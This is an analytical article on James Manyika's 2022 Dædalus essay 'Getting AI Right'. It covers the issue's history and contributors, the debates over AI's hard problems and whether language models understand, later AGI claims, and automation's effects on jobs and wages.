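# James Manyika's Essay "Getting AI Right" (Dædalus, Spring 2022)

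## The essay, the issue and its editor

"Getting AI Right: Introductory Notes on AI & Society" is an essay by James Manyika, who did research in robotics, spent 26 years at the consultancy McKinsey & Company and joined Google in early 2022. It opens the Spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the quarterly journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Manyika was the issue's guest editor. The Academy published the essay on 13 April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the essay is a guide to the 25 others in the issue. The rest is an argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is worth pursuing.

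Manyika (2022), in *Getting AI Right*, builds that argument on three questions he finds in the essays. The first is where we are in AI's development. He answers that machines that learn from data have produced a decade of striking results, but hard problems remain, and researchers disagree about whether present methods can solve them. The second is what opportunities and challenges AI poses for society. He expects large economic and scientific gains, but also disrupted jobs, biased decisions and a race between companies and between countries. The third is how much about AI is really about us. He thinks quite a lot is, because people have to say what they mean by intelligence or fairness when a machine imitates them. Finally, he asks whether AI is worth pursuing. He thinks stopping is unrealistic, and he answers with "a conditional yes", provided people get a list of hard issues right.

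Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, called "AI" a "suitcase word" because people pack so much into it. Some definitions compare machines with humans, so that AI is a computer's ability to do tasks that people associate with intelligent beings. Others leave humans out and count any system that perceives its environment and acts to give itself the best chance of achieving its goals. Manyika notes that his contributors use both kinds. His distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters more. Developers build and tune narrow AI for specific tasks, such as playing chess. AGI would be at least as powerful as humans and would apply to any problem or situation, and in some versions of the idea it could also improve itself and set its own goals. "At least as powerful as humans" does not specify which humans, but late in the essay Manyika separates comparison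 with the best person at a task from comparison with an average one.

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on vast amounts of text and produces language in reply to a prompt. The best known in 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Manyika (2022), in *Afterword*, likens such a model to a well-prepared student who sees an exam question for the first time. To try this out, he gave a successor of GPT-3 old exam questions from All Souls College, Oxford, and printed the answers unedited. The model answered no on one run and yes on another when asked whether Gödel's incompleteness results show that a computer is a poor model of the mind.

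### Why Dædalus came back to AI

*Dædalus* had published on AI before. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thought the field was years, perhaps decades, from keeping its economic and military promises, and found its practical uses the less interesting part of the subject. Four years later the journal devoted a whole issue to the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), with fourteen essays. The symbolic approach, which tries to build intelligence by representing knowledge as symbols and reasoning over them with rules, had dominated since the 1960s. When the essays were written, the connectionist approach, which uses networks of simple units that learn from data, was coming back. Seymour Papert, who with Minsky had written the best-known attack on early neural networks, recalled that nobody at a planning meeting in late 1985 suggested that connectionism would soon be the main topic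 of discussion.

Hilary Putnam, a philosopher at Harvard, thought the whole issue premature. In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, Putnam (1988) asked whether AI had taught anyone anything important about the mind, and was inclined to say no. He classed AI as a subbranch of engineering, and saw expert systems, which AI researchers were proudest of at the time, as high-speed database searchers. He described a symposium where a famous researcher said, with a show of modesty, that machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program, and pointed out that somebody had to revise it for each new story.

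Putnam's main argument concerned induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Logicians have rules for valid deduction, but nobody has found equivalent rules for induction. Putnam borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that no one who has ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. We obviously shouldn't predict that an Inuit speaker who walks in will lose the language, but it is hard to explain why without appealing to background knowledge, and a machine would have to get that knowledge from somewhere. Researchers could try to write it all down, which would take generations and might yield only a gigantic expert system. Or they could build a device that picks it up from people, as a child does. Putnam thought only this second project deserved the name "artificial intelligence".

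Putnam was not hopeful about AI. If evolution made the mind by tinkering, adding one trick after another with no master program behind them, the number of tricks to copy might be astronomical. He made an exception for relatively closed areas such as theorem proving in pure mathematics. The optimistic alternative was a "topic-neutral" way of learning, general enough to pick up both language and inductive habits without a huge stock of built-in knowledge. Putnam thought nobody had an interesting idea of how that might work, and he suggested that *Dædalus* "wait until AI achieves something and then have an issue."

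Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, replied to Putnam in the next essay, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (Dennett, 1988). He complained that Putnam had considered a single master program and a vast collection of tricks but left out the most likely possibility, which lay between them. The mind could be a gadget, partly well designed and partly improvised, like much else in biology. Dennett thought that argument alone could not settle whether engineers could reproduce such a mind. He described an AI program as a thought experiment that has to run on a computer, so it can fail to work as its author hoped, which rarely happens with philosophers' thought experiments. His test case was a plan Putnam had dismissed, writing down everything a sensible person knows. Douglas Lenat was already attempting this in a project called CYC. Dennett conceded that most leading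 people in AI shared Putnam's low opinion of CYC, but he thought the only way to find out whether it would work was to build it.

Dennett also argued that new problems are as valuable as solutions, and that AI had found a deep one. An agent needs not only knowledge but also a way to bring the right piece of it to mind at the right moment, and philosophers had hardly noticed that this was difficult. Putnam gave the final reply in an endnote, where he denied ever claiming that success was impossible and accused Dennett of repeating the insults AI researchers throw at philosophers.

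Manyika uses the quarrel to justify his own issue. He quotes Putnam's complaint and Putnam's condition, notes that this is the first *Dædalus* volume on AI since 1988, and credits most of the developments in between to machine learning. He implies that the condition has been met but never argues it. On the evidence of 2022, this is about half right. Language models learn a language, and a great deal of background knowledge with it, by a general method of learning from text, which is close to what Putnam called the optimistic view. (Putnam's essay mentions the connectionist ideas behind them only in a parenthesis.) But Putnam also wanted someone to explain how such learning works and, above all, wanted to know what it shows about the mind. Building a network that learns does not by itself explain learning. On what AI shows about the mind, Manyika draws on Dennett, who concluded that AI had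 solved none of the ancient riddles about the mind but had given philosophers new ways to discipline their imagination. Manyika suggests that language models may finally have fulfilled this promise.

Manyika makes one mistake in describing the exchange between Putnam and Dennett. He attributes to Putnam an "indictment" that AI has "utterly failed" to solve in 25 years what philosophy has failed to solve in two thousand. The words are Dennett's mocking summary of Putnam, whose essay contains no such sentence. Manyika's endnote cites Dennett, but anyone reading only the main text would think Putnam wrote the line.

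### How the issue came together

David Oxtoby, then the Academy's president, called the issue one of the largest and most timely in recent years. In *From the President*, Oxtoby (2022) counts 27 essays, including Manyika's introduction and afterword. The contents pages of Dædalus' *AI & Society* (2022) arrange the 25 contributed essays in ten sections. The journal publishes by invitation only and has been free to read online since January 2021.

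| Section | Essays | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Beginnings & progress | 2 | The history of AI; what follows if it succeeds |
| Building blocks, systems & applications | 2 | Deep learning and its hardware; AI and cognitive work |
| Machine vision, robots & agents | 3 | Computer vision; robotics; groups of humans and machines |
| Language & reasoning | 3 | Language models; common sense; machine creativity |
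| Philosophical laboratories & mirrors | 3 | Language and the human; machine understanding; art and race |
| Inequality, justice & ethics | 2 | Distributive justice; humanistic ethics |
| The economy & future of work | 3 | Income and wealth; jobs; human-like AI as an economic trap |
| Great power competition & national security | 2 | Rivalry between states; ethics of automated decisions |
| The law & public trust | 3 | Distrust of AI; democracy; regulation |
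| Seeing rooms & governance | 2 | Social data; AI in public services |

Manyika says half the sections cover AI's development and half cover its interaction with society, which puts 13 essays in the first half and 12 in the second. The division is not strict, since the fifth section falls in the development half but includes Michele Elam's essay on AI, art and race, which is entirely social criticism.

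The fullest account of how Manyika picked the authors is Struntz's *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"* (2022). It is a friendly source, an interview in the Academy's own Bulletin by an assistant editor who had worked on the issue. Manyika told her that he wanted people at the frontier of their fields, expertise ranging from machine vision to law, and diverse views about AI's progress and effects. He also wanted to keep the issue from becoming a general collection on technology and society, and it grew until he could add no more.

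He envied the 1988 authors their meeting at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they argued over early drafts in discussions the editor of the time called "animated and contentious". The laboratory also gave the journal a grant. Covid ruled out a similar meeting for the 2022 group, and the issue may be weaker as a result. The 1988 exchange between Putnam and Dennett is so lively partly because each had read the other before going to press.

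Manyika also told Struntz what he thought the issue lacked. He would have liked more on AI as a research tool, which is the subject of *Dædalus*'s Winter/Spring 2026 issue. He also named the governance of AI itself and the position of countries not at the forefront of developing it. And he wanted a deeper discussion of the unsolved technical problems, including whether current approaches are sufficient and whether AGI is possible, which is surprising given that the issue has 13 essays on AI's development.

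### From Zimbabwe to Google

Manyika became seriously interested in AI in 1989, when he took on a project to model and train a neural network as an undergraduate at the University of Zimbabwe. He went on to research AI and robotics at Oxford, then joined McKinsey, where he chaired the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's economic research arm. His essay draws on MGI's studies of automation and jobs. He also worked on Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and the university's 100-Year Study of AI. President Obama made him vice chair of the White House's Global Development Council. He held fellowships at Stanford, Oxford and DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In early 2022 he became Google's first Senior Vice President for Technology and Society.

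Manyika probably chose most of the authors before he took the Google job, which matters for judging the issue. He says he was putting the volume together in the autumn of 2021, and he had taken the job by the time the essay appeared.

Manyika's author biography lists his Google post, his DeepMind fellowship and his years at McKinsey. In the essay he says that his own involvement with AI colours the themes of the issue, and that he has worked with laboratories developing AI systems. When he reports that most studies project that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, he adds that he took part in some of them, and his endnotes cite four MGI reports with his name on them. But he does not mention his fellowship when he names DeepMind as one of the two best-known organisations pursuing AGI, or his job when he discusses Google's language model LaMDA. Both are disclosed only in the biography.

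### Industry's share of the pages

At least five of the 25 essays came from people then working at companies that build AI. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, wrote *Themes from 2021 and Beyond* (2022). Mira Murati, OpenAI's Senior Vice President of Research and Product, wrote *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022). Kevin Scott was Microsoft's chief technology officer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas worked at Google, and Iason Gabriel worked at DeepMind. Eric Schmidt, who had once run Google, wrote on national security. OpenAI's models also produced the pictures on the inside covers and the exam answers in the afterword, where Manyika thanks Murati and the company's research team for their help.

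Four of those five essays are in the half of the issue about AI's development, and their authors often describe their own employers' work. The endnotes to Dean's essay on deep learning (2022) draw heavily on Google papers and blog posts. Murati, writing about OpenAI's GPT-3, is frank about some of its faults, such as its trouble with long passages and with whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and she warns that such models make misinformation cheaper to produce. She also calls OpenAI's next set of models an important milestone towards AI that does what humans want. A good deal of this half's account of the technology therefore comes from the firms selling it, though there were good reasons to invite people who had built these systems.

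Academics wrote most of the rest, and several criticize how the industry thinks. Elam argues that technologies like AI present one conception of being human as universal. John Tasioulas, a philosopher, criticizes the assumption among developers that ethics means satisfying as many preferences as possible. Diane Coyle, an economist, describes what goes wrong when markets decide how AI uses social data. Some of the best-known critics of language models and of the technology companies, however, appear only in Manyika's citations. They include the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who deny that such models understand anything, and Timnit Gebru, who has shown how AI can worsen discrimination. The planners of the 1988 issue had insisted on including critics, one of whom told the journal not to bother with an issue on AI. Nothing in Manyika's description of his 25 essays suggests that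 any of them takes that view.

None of this makes the essay a company document. Manyika ends it by complaining that too much of the world's talent and money goes into commercial uses of AI, a criticism that a corporate communications office would not have written. If industry's presence shaped the issue, its influence is more likely to show in the gap he admits on governance, because the interests of companies and the public differ most clearly there.

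In *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Wally Boston, a longtime subscriber to *Dædalus*, welcomed the issue's "all-star group of contributors". A columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the student newspaper of Dartmouth College, accused Murati of staying in a "sales mode" about the jobs AI might destroy, and quoted her *Dædalus* essay to show how she views human creativity. The columnist did not criticize Manyika's selection of contributors.

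### Two versions of the text

The essay is available in two versions. The PDF of Manyika's *Getting AI Right* (2022) has the original April text, while the Academy updated the web page on 16 May 2022. The longest addition concerns Ash Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense. In the PDF, Carter only draws lessons from nuclear weapons and other security technologies. On the web page, he also argues that engineering methods can keep automated decisions within ethical bounds, and that holding to such values does not put the United States at a disadvantage. The web page also adds a sentence on Tasioulas's suggestion that the ethical problems of AGI may resemble those we still have with nonhuman animals.

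The remaining additions are short. Manyika now names Laura Weidinger, whose work on the risks of language models was previously cited in an endnote. He includes scale and consolidation among the market effects of competition in AI, and notes that AI papers often compare their results with average and expert humans. A more important addition comes after he describes proposals for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or ought to want. He adds that some varieties of AGI may not be based on the preferred approaches. He says elsewhere in both versions that several kinds of AGI could emerge, but only the web page includes the implication that a sound method of alignment would not help with a system whose builders had not used it.

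## How far AI had come, and how far it had to go

Manyika takes one definition of AI, which compares machines with humans, from *Britannica*, and another, based on pursuing goals, from a 1998 textbook by David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel. Anyone who uses the first will measure progress by how closely machines match people, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in the same issue that this encourages developers to replace workers. The goal-based definition covers some very simple devices, such as a thermostat, which senses the temperature and acts on it, but it fits GPT-3 badly, since GPT-3 took in only text and had no obvious goals of its own. Manyika doesn't say which definition he prefers.

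What people call AI also changes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in 2006 that once a technique becomes common and useful, people stop calling it AI. Manyika describes the opposite happening by 2022, with companies, researchers and governments applying the term to data science and to automation of every sort. He attributes this partly to hype and partly to AI's real success. Bender (2026) is more critical, arguing that because people keep taking the term over for new purposes, a discussion of AI without a working definition risks incoherence. Bender adds that definitions based on human intelligence tend to fail because that idea is itself ill defined.

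### Symbols and networks

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the leading advocates of the symbolic approach, relied on heuristic search, which treats a problem as a space of possible answers and uses rules of thumb to decide where to look. Manyika returns to this history in *Introductory Notes* (2026), which opens a *Dædalus* issue on AI and science. He describes the approach's early triumph in 1956, when a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Later programs called expert systems applied rules taken from specialists. They were stalling by the late 1980s because collecting the rules was slow and expensive, and the rules failed on unusual cases.

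The connectionist approach is just as old. In 1951, Marvin Minsky, who later championed symbolic AI, helped build a learning network that simulated a rat in a maze. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, another machine that learned from data, followed in 1957. Back-propagation revived the approach in the 1980s. It works backwards from a network's error to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly. Large language models still learn this way. They are trained to predict missing or upcoming words, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

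Games are Manyika's best example of what AI systems achieved through learning. Early systems learned from expert human play. Later ones improved by playing against themselves, and eventually a single system learned several games without being given the rules. At each stage the builders put in less human knowledge and got a more general system, which is why Manyika sees a hint of general intelligence in the results.

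### Shortcomings and hard problems

Manyika uses "shortcoming" to mean a way in which existing AI systems go wrong, such as producing biased or false output, invading people's privacy, behaving unsafely or reaching decisions that nobody can explain. He also counts the lack of diversity among the people who build AI as a shortcoming. A hard problem is something AI cannot yet do that would make it more capable or more general. The distinction is useful because fixing a shortcoming makes a system safer to use, while solving a hard problem makes it more powerful and may add to the risks.

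Shortcomings and hard problems can overlap, though. A language model that invents a court case has a shortcoming, but it may do so because it can't distinguish information it has learned from information it is making up, which is one of the hard problems Manyika lists.

The list has six general items, which Manyika names but does not explain:

- One-shot learning means picking up something new from a single example, as a child can learn to recognise giraffes from one picture. GPT-3 could already do a version of this with examples in its prompt, but it kept nothing once the conversation ended.
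- Generalisation across domains means using in one area what one learned in another. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered deep learning, named a close relative of this problem in their Turing Lecture: networks do badly on cases that differ from their training data.
- Causal reasoning means working out what brings about what, as opposed to what merely goes together.
- Grounding is the connection between words and the things they stand for. A system that has only read about lemons knows which words turn up near "sour", but has never tasted anything.
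- "Complexities of timescales and memory" covers acting over seconds, months and years at once, and remembering what matters in between.
- Meta-cognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including knowing when one doesn't know. The model that answered Manyika's question about Gödel with a no and then a yes showed little sign of it.

Of AI's open problems, causal reasoning has the most exact description, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He describes a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is association, such as how often people who take a drug recover, written P(recovery | drug). The middle rung is intervention, such as how often people would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug, written P(recovery | do(drug)). These probabilities differ if, say, mostly healthy people choose to take the drug. The top rung is counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the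 drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Researchers can't answer questions on the upper two rungs from records of who took the drug and who recovered unless they also assume something about the causes at work. In 2026, Manyika still placed deep learning mostly on the bottom rung.

### Are existing methods enough?

Deep learning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and ever larger models dominated AI in 2022. Manyika asks whether these approaches could solve the hard problems or whether researchers would also need others, such as designs borrowed from neuroscience or reasoning based on logic and probability.

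Much of the case for existing methods rests on their record. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, credits the decade's progress to hardware built for machine learning and to open-source software that spread its use. Scott (2022), in *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means*, describes AI systems as tools that help people with a growing range of cognitive work, and attributes their increasing generality to new algorithms, data and computing power. This record shows that the methods had worked so far, but not that they would be enough. Scott also makes a theoretical argument, drawn from Ray Solomonoff's early work on prediction. The shortest description of a body of data is usually the rule that produced it, so a system that compresses its data well has probably found rules that will hold for new cases.

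"Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the bolder claim that an agent trying to maximise a reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, language, social skill and the other parts of intelligence, because each helps it to get more reward. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to see, remember where it buried its nuts and outwit rivals. The hypothesis is weak because it doesn't specify how much experience a machine would need. Evolution may count as a case of reward producing intelligence, but it took hundreds of millions of years. Manyika cites the paper for the view that current approaches have further to go, but it is not an argument for scaling up language models.

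Stuart Russell thinks deep learning builds "circuitry" without "concepts". A network can approximate almost any pattern, but it may need an enormous number of examples to capture something that a line of logic or a short program expresses exactly. Yejin Choi thinks AI stays brittle because it lacks common sense, the unstated knowledge people use to see that an elephant won't fit through a doorway. Choi favours a blend of symbolic and neural methods over a return to formal logic, which handles such loose everyday inferences badly.

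Christopher Manning only partly shares this view. Manyika cites him alongside Choi on how hard reasoning and common sense remain, but in his own essay Manning also sees the first inklings of a more general form of AI in language models. He expects similar models to extend to other kinds of sensory experience.

Manyika says that the AI community is divided, without taking a side, and that many believe current approaches "have yet to reach their limits". People could agree with that and still think the limits fall well short of AGI. His own view is that DeepMind and OpenAI had shown increasingly general results but were "still a long way from AGI".

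### Do language models understand?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between those and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It does well with small talk. But when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no idea what to suggest, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

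In an essay in the issue about Google's language model LaMDA, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that statistics do amount to understanding in any testable sense. He suspects that people keep redefining "understanding" as whatever machines cannot yet do. Manyika supports this by quoting Pamela McCorduck, who wrote in her history of AI that each new success met "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking.'"

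This disagreement is partly about how to define meaning. Under Bender and Koller's definition, no conversation, however good, could show that a model trained only on text had learned meaning, while under Agüera y Arcas's, a good enough conversation is sufficient. But the octopus story also includes a prediction about behaviour, which has held up poorly, since current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can correctly reply that the models' training text is full of such advice, but that makes the test much weaker than it seemed in 2020. Their argument also does not cover models that learn from images or from acting in the world, which have more than form to learn from. Manning's view that meaning comes in degrees is more useful. Someone who has only read that a shehnai is a kind of Indian oboe knows part of what the word means, and would know more after hearing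 one.

Manyika only reports this dispute too, but he leans toward Agüera y Arcas, giving him several sentences and a supporting quotation, and Bender and Koller one sentence. Agüera y Arcas was also among the people who commented on a draft. Manyika then asks, without answering, whether what machines do differs from what humans do "in any way other than how it is being done".

### Compared to what?

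People have always asked how good AI is, and Manyika says they should also ask what it is being compared with. He offers four comparisons: the best humans at an activity, the average person whom society employs or licenses to do it, the whole range of human abilities, and what society needs AI to do. He thinks the last may matter most.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a fleet of driverless cars has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but a few of the cars have driven into roadworks and one has tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

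The fleet is much safer than the average licensed driver, since people have five injury crashes for every one of its own. Manyika's question of whether to raise the standard for human drivers as machines improve would therefore be a practical one. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the figure is much less useful for comparing the fleet with the best drivers, such as a sober professional with thirty years' experience.

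The trouble self-driving cars have with roadworks and police reflects a limit on the range of situations they can handle. Almost any licensed driver, even a bad one, knows not to drive around a police car that is blocking the road. A low average crash rate can hide these failures, since closures and police blocks make up a tiny share of all miles driven. The failures may also come in clusters, because every car runs the same software.

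A regulator might decide that society needs cars that respect roadworks and police as well as crash rarely, and keep the fleet off the road until it meets that standard. Some passengers could then end up travelling in more dangerous vehicles. This example supports Manyika's claim that such outcomes are choices, since another regulator could look at the same evidence and choose a narrower ban, or none.

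He also predicted that the best humans would outperform AI in many activities "for the foreseeable future". He did not name the activities, which makes the prediction hard to check.

### Four years later

In 2022 Manyika called it a grand challenge to get AI to understand science and mathematics and to develop novel concepts. In the 2026 introduction he wrote more specifically that AI was good at finding complicated mathematical constructions but "currently lacks the capacity for deep new insights", so for now it supported human intuition and did not produce new theory on its own.

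He bases this partly on work by the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues with systems like AlphaEvolve. They found that such systems do well when a problem can be turned into a score they can improve step by step, and struggle otherwise. The finding covers one kind of system at one moment in a fast-moving field, so it is weak evidence for a judgment about AI in general.

For science more broadly, Manyika's 2026 introduction suggests that inventing new theories is the hardest part for current AI, and cites the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark thinks a model that predicts planetary orbits with 99.9% accuracy but cannot derive Kepler's laws is a tool for engineering, not physics. His group's program AI Feynman has recovered a hundred equations from a physics textbook, but all of them were already known. Ideas themselves no longer seem scarce. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues,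 2026), which Manyika co-wrote, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, though this does not show how many of the hypotheses are any good.

Manyika's view of AGI has changed the most. On 16 September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on AGI's effects. Its directors are Manyika and two co-founders of DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. The institute's home page introduces their opening essay with the words "As we near AGI". According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They concede that today's systems fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps "to be closed soon".

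This standard is about as demanding as the one in the 2022 essay, so the directors have not brought AGI nearer by choosing an easier standard. They work for a company that is trying to build AGI, but they are more cautious than some. Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, in the same month that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test.

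The same report gives evidence on the hard problems from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments where it has to discover the goal and plan how to reach it, with no written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. This is real progress on learning from little experience and coping with the unfamiliar. The gap between the scores suggests that much of what was missing was memory, and that fairly ordinary engineering could supply it. But remembering its reasoning during a test is still much less than learning on the job for years. Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems* reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis listed that kind of continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the main things current systems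 lacked.

People who once agreed about methods now disagree too. Manyika's 2026 issue opens with separate conversations with Hassabis and LeCun, who differ over the limits of language models and the breakthroughs still to come. In his introduction, Manyika adds the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who treats it as an empirical fact that scaling works and expects large enough models to learn the causal mechanisms of biology from enough data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who used to advocate scaling, now sees diminishing returns from it and wants a new paradigm. Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is Enough", still believes that general learning beats built-in human knowledge, but he calls language models on their own a dead end because they stop learning after training.

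Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may also come from societies of AI agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. If so, existing methods could be enough for AGI even though Sutton is right about each model by itself.

A test that both sides accept beforehand would settle the matter. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* describes one that Hassabis has proposed, which is to train a model on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model could not have read the answer. A failure would prove little, because current models learn from far more text than exists from 1911 or earlier, and the problem might be the data rather than the method. Success would be hard to dismiss, but only if the two sides had first agreed what counts as an existing method.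 By late 2026 that phrase covered language models with reinforcement learning, added memory and teams of agents, and a critic who asked for something new in 2022 could fairly say that some of it had arrived.

Researchers could check Amodei's claim about biology more quickly. They could train a model only on observations of cells, use it to predict the effect of switching off a gene that nobody has switched off before, and then do the experiment.

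## Work, wages and inequality

Manyika begins his account of AI's effects on society with jobs, the topic people discuss most. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on technology and automation, which concluded that technology "destroys jobs, but not work". Manyika reports that most recent studies agree, and that over time economies gain more jobs than they lose. He considers the transition the hard part, because people have to move between industries and occupations and learn new skills, and some will earn less afterwards.

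### Jobs lost and jobs gained

Manyika was the lead author of one of these studies, MGI's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017). The researchers split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and judged which ones existing technology could do. Those activities took up about half of all working time, but fewer than 5% of occupations consisted entirely of them. The researchers then modelled how fast 46 countries might adopt the technology up to 2030. Separately, they estimated how many jobs would come from rising incomes, ageing populations and investment in things like buildings and energy.

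In MGI's slowest scenario, automation displaces almost no workers. It displaces 400 million worldwide in the middle scenario and 800 million in the fastest. The number of people who have to move to a different category of occupation rises from 75 million in the middle scenario to 375 million in the fastest. New demand creates 555 to 890 million jobs. MGI expected a net gain, but its ranges for jobs lost and jobs created overlap. In the fastest scenario, with job creation at the bottom of its range, the world would lose 245 million more jobs than it gained.

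*The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, which MGI published in 2023 after Manyika had left, raised the estimated share of working time that technology could in theory automate from half to between 60% and 70%. It also estimated that half of today's work might be automated about a decade sooner than MGI had previously projected.

In his endnotes, Manyika cites the 2017 study alongside three works by academics, which support him better on wages than on the number of jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a theory of how automation removes and restores work, not a forecast. Brynjolfsson's chapter is titled "The Problem Is Wages, Not Jobs". David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds of MIT describe an American labour market with "plenty of jobs but little economic security", in a passage quoted in MIT Sloan's *Why 'the future of AI is the future of work'*. The expectation of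 a net gain in jobs rests largely on experience with earlier technologies.

### Why this time could be different

Manyika gives two reasons why AI might break the pattern. The first is that technology may now change faster than workers and institutions can adapt. The second is that earlier machines mostly took over physical and routine work, while AI is starting to do cognitive and creative work and tasks that need tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. He adds that AI may eventually be able to do even work that requires empathy.

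Spence (2022), in *Automation, Augmentation, Value Creation & the Distribution of Income & Wealth*, explains why some kinds of work have been easier to automate than others. Programmers could once automate a task only if somebody could write down its steps. Bookkeeping met that condition, but recognising a face did not, because nearly everyone can do it and nobody can fully explain how. Machine learning avoids this problem by learning from examples. Earlier automation mainly hit middle-income jobs, but Spence guesses that AI will disrupt work at every income level.

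The quotation Manyika uses to sum up this argument is also a reason for caution about it. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said in 1957, 65 years before the essay, that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future".

Manyika says people who accept that this time could be different usually get one of two replies. The first is that people will pay for things done by other people for their own sake, even when machines do them better. Chess fans, for example, still follow human players long after computers overtook them. But chess supports very few professionals, and the customers in such a market need an income. The second reply is that AI will create enough wealth to provide for everybody without human labour, leaving people with what John Maynard Keynes called their "permanent problem", how to use their freedom well. Manyika says most researchers think this future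 is not close.

To show how large the wealth could be, Manyika takes a figure from Stuart Russell: with AGI, world GDP could reach $750 trillion a year, ten times its present level. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, arrives at it by choosing a standard of living. He takes the 88th percentile in the United States, which means living better than 88% of Americans, and supposes that everyone on Earth reaches it. That would raise world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, or about $95,000 a person. He then works out what the extra income would be worth today if it continued forever, using a discount rate of 5%:

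($750 trillion − $76 trillion) / 0.05 ≈ $13.5 quadrillion

If AGI took 20 years to phase in, the value would be $6.8 quadrillion. Russell points out that the last tenfold rise in world GDP per person took 190 years and many inventions. Another tenfold rise would need no revolutionary technology besides AGI, which would apply existing knowledge at a much greater scale.

The $750 trillion is therefore the value of a goal, and Russell doesn't forecast that anyone will reach it. He calculates the figure by assuming equal living standards. Manyika quotes the total without that assumption, which leaves open the possibility that most of the money would go to a tenth of humanity. Russell says everyone could in principle have a whole organisation of robots and software at their disposal, "politics and economics aside", but he warns that companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology. He also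 expects land and human attention to become relatively more expensive, so even people with far higher incomes might struggle to buy a house.

### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) explains why abundance might not reach people whose work nobody needs. It distinguishes automation, which uses machines to do what workers already do, from augmentation, which lets workers do things they couldn't do before. Both raise productivity, but augmented workers remain indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. When a machine replaces the worker, more of the gain goes to whoever owns the machine. Jet engines are an example of augmentation. They let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose too.

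Brynjolfsson argues that companies have to share money and decisions with many people because nobody can buy the knowledge in another person's head, and no one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business. Once knowledge is in a machine, one owner can hold a great deal of it. Owners can then use their wealth to gain political influence and secure rules that protect that wealth. A rich, fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but the people receiving it would have little power to object if the payments stopped. Brynjolfsson calls this situation the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

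He compares the danger to what happened with free trade. Economists advised governments to open their markets and compensate the people who lost out, but the winners gained power and went back on the compensation.

Brynjolfsson thinks three groups have reasons to fall into the trap. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign a business, and labour is the largest cost at almost every company. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two businesses that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the one with employees generates payroll taxes and income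 tax on wages.

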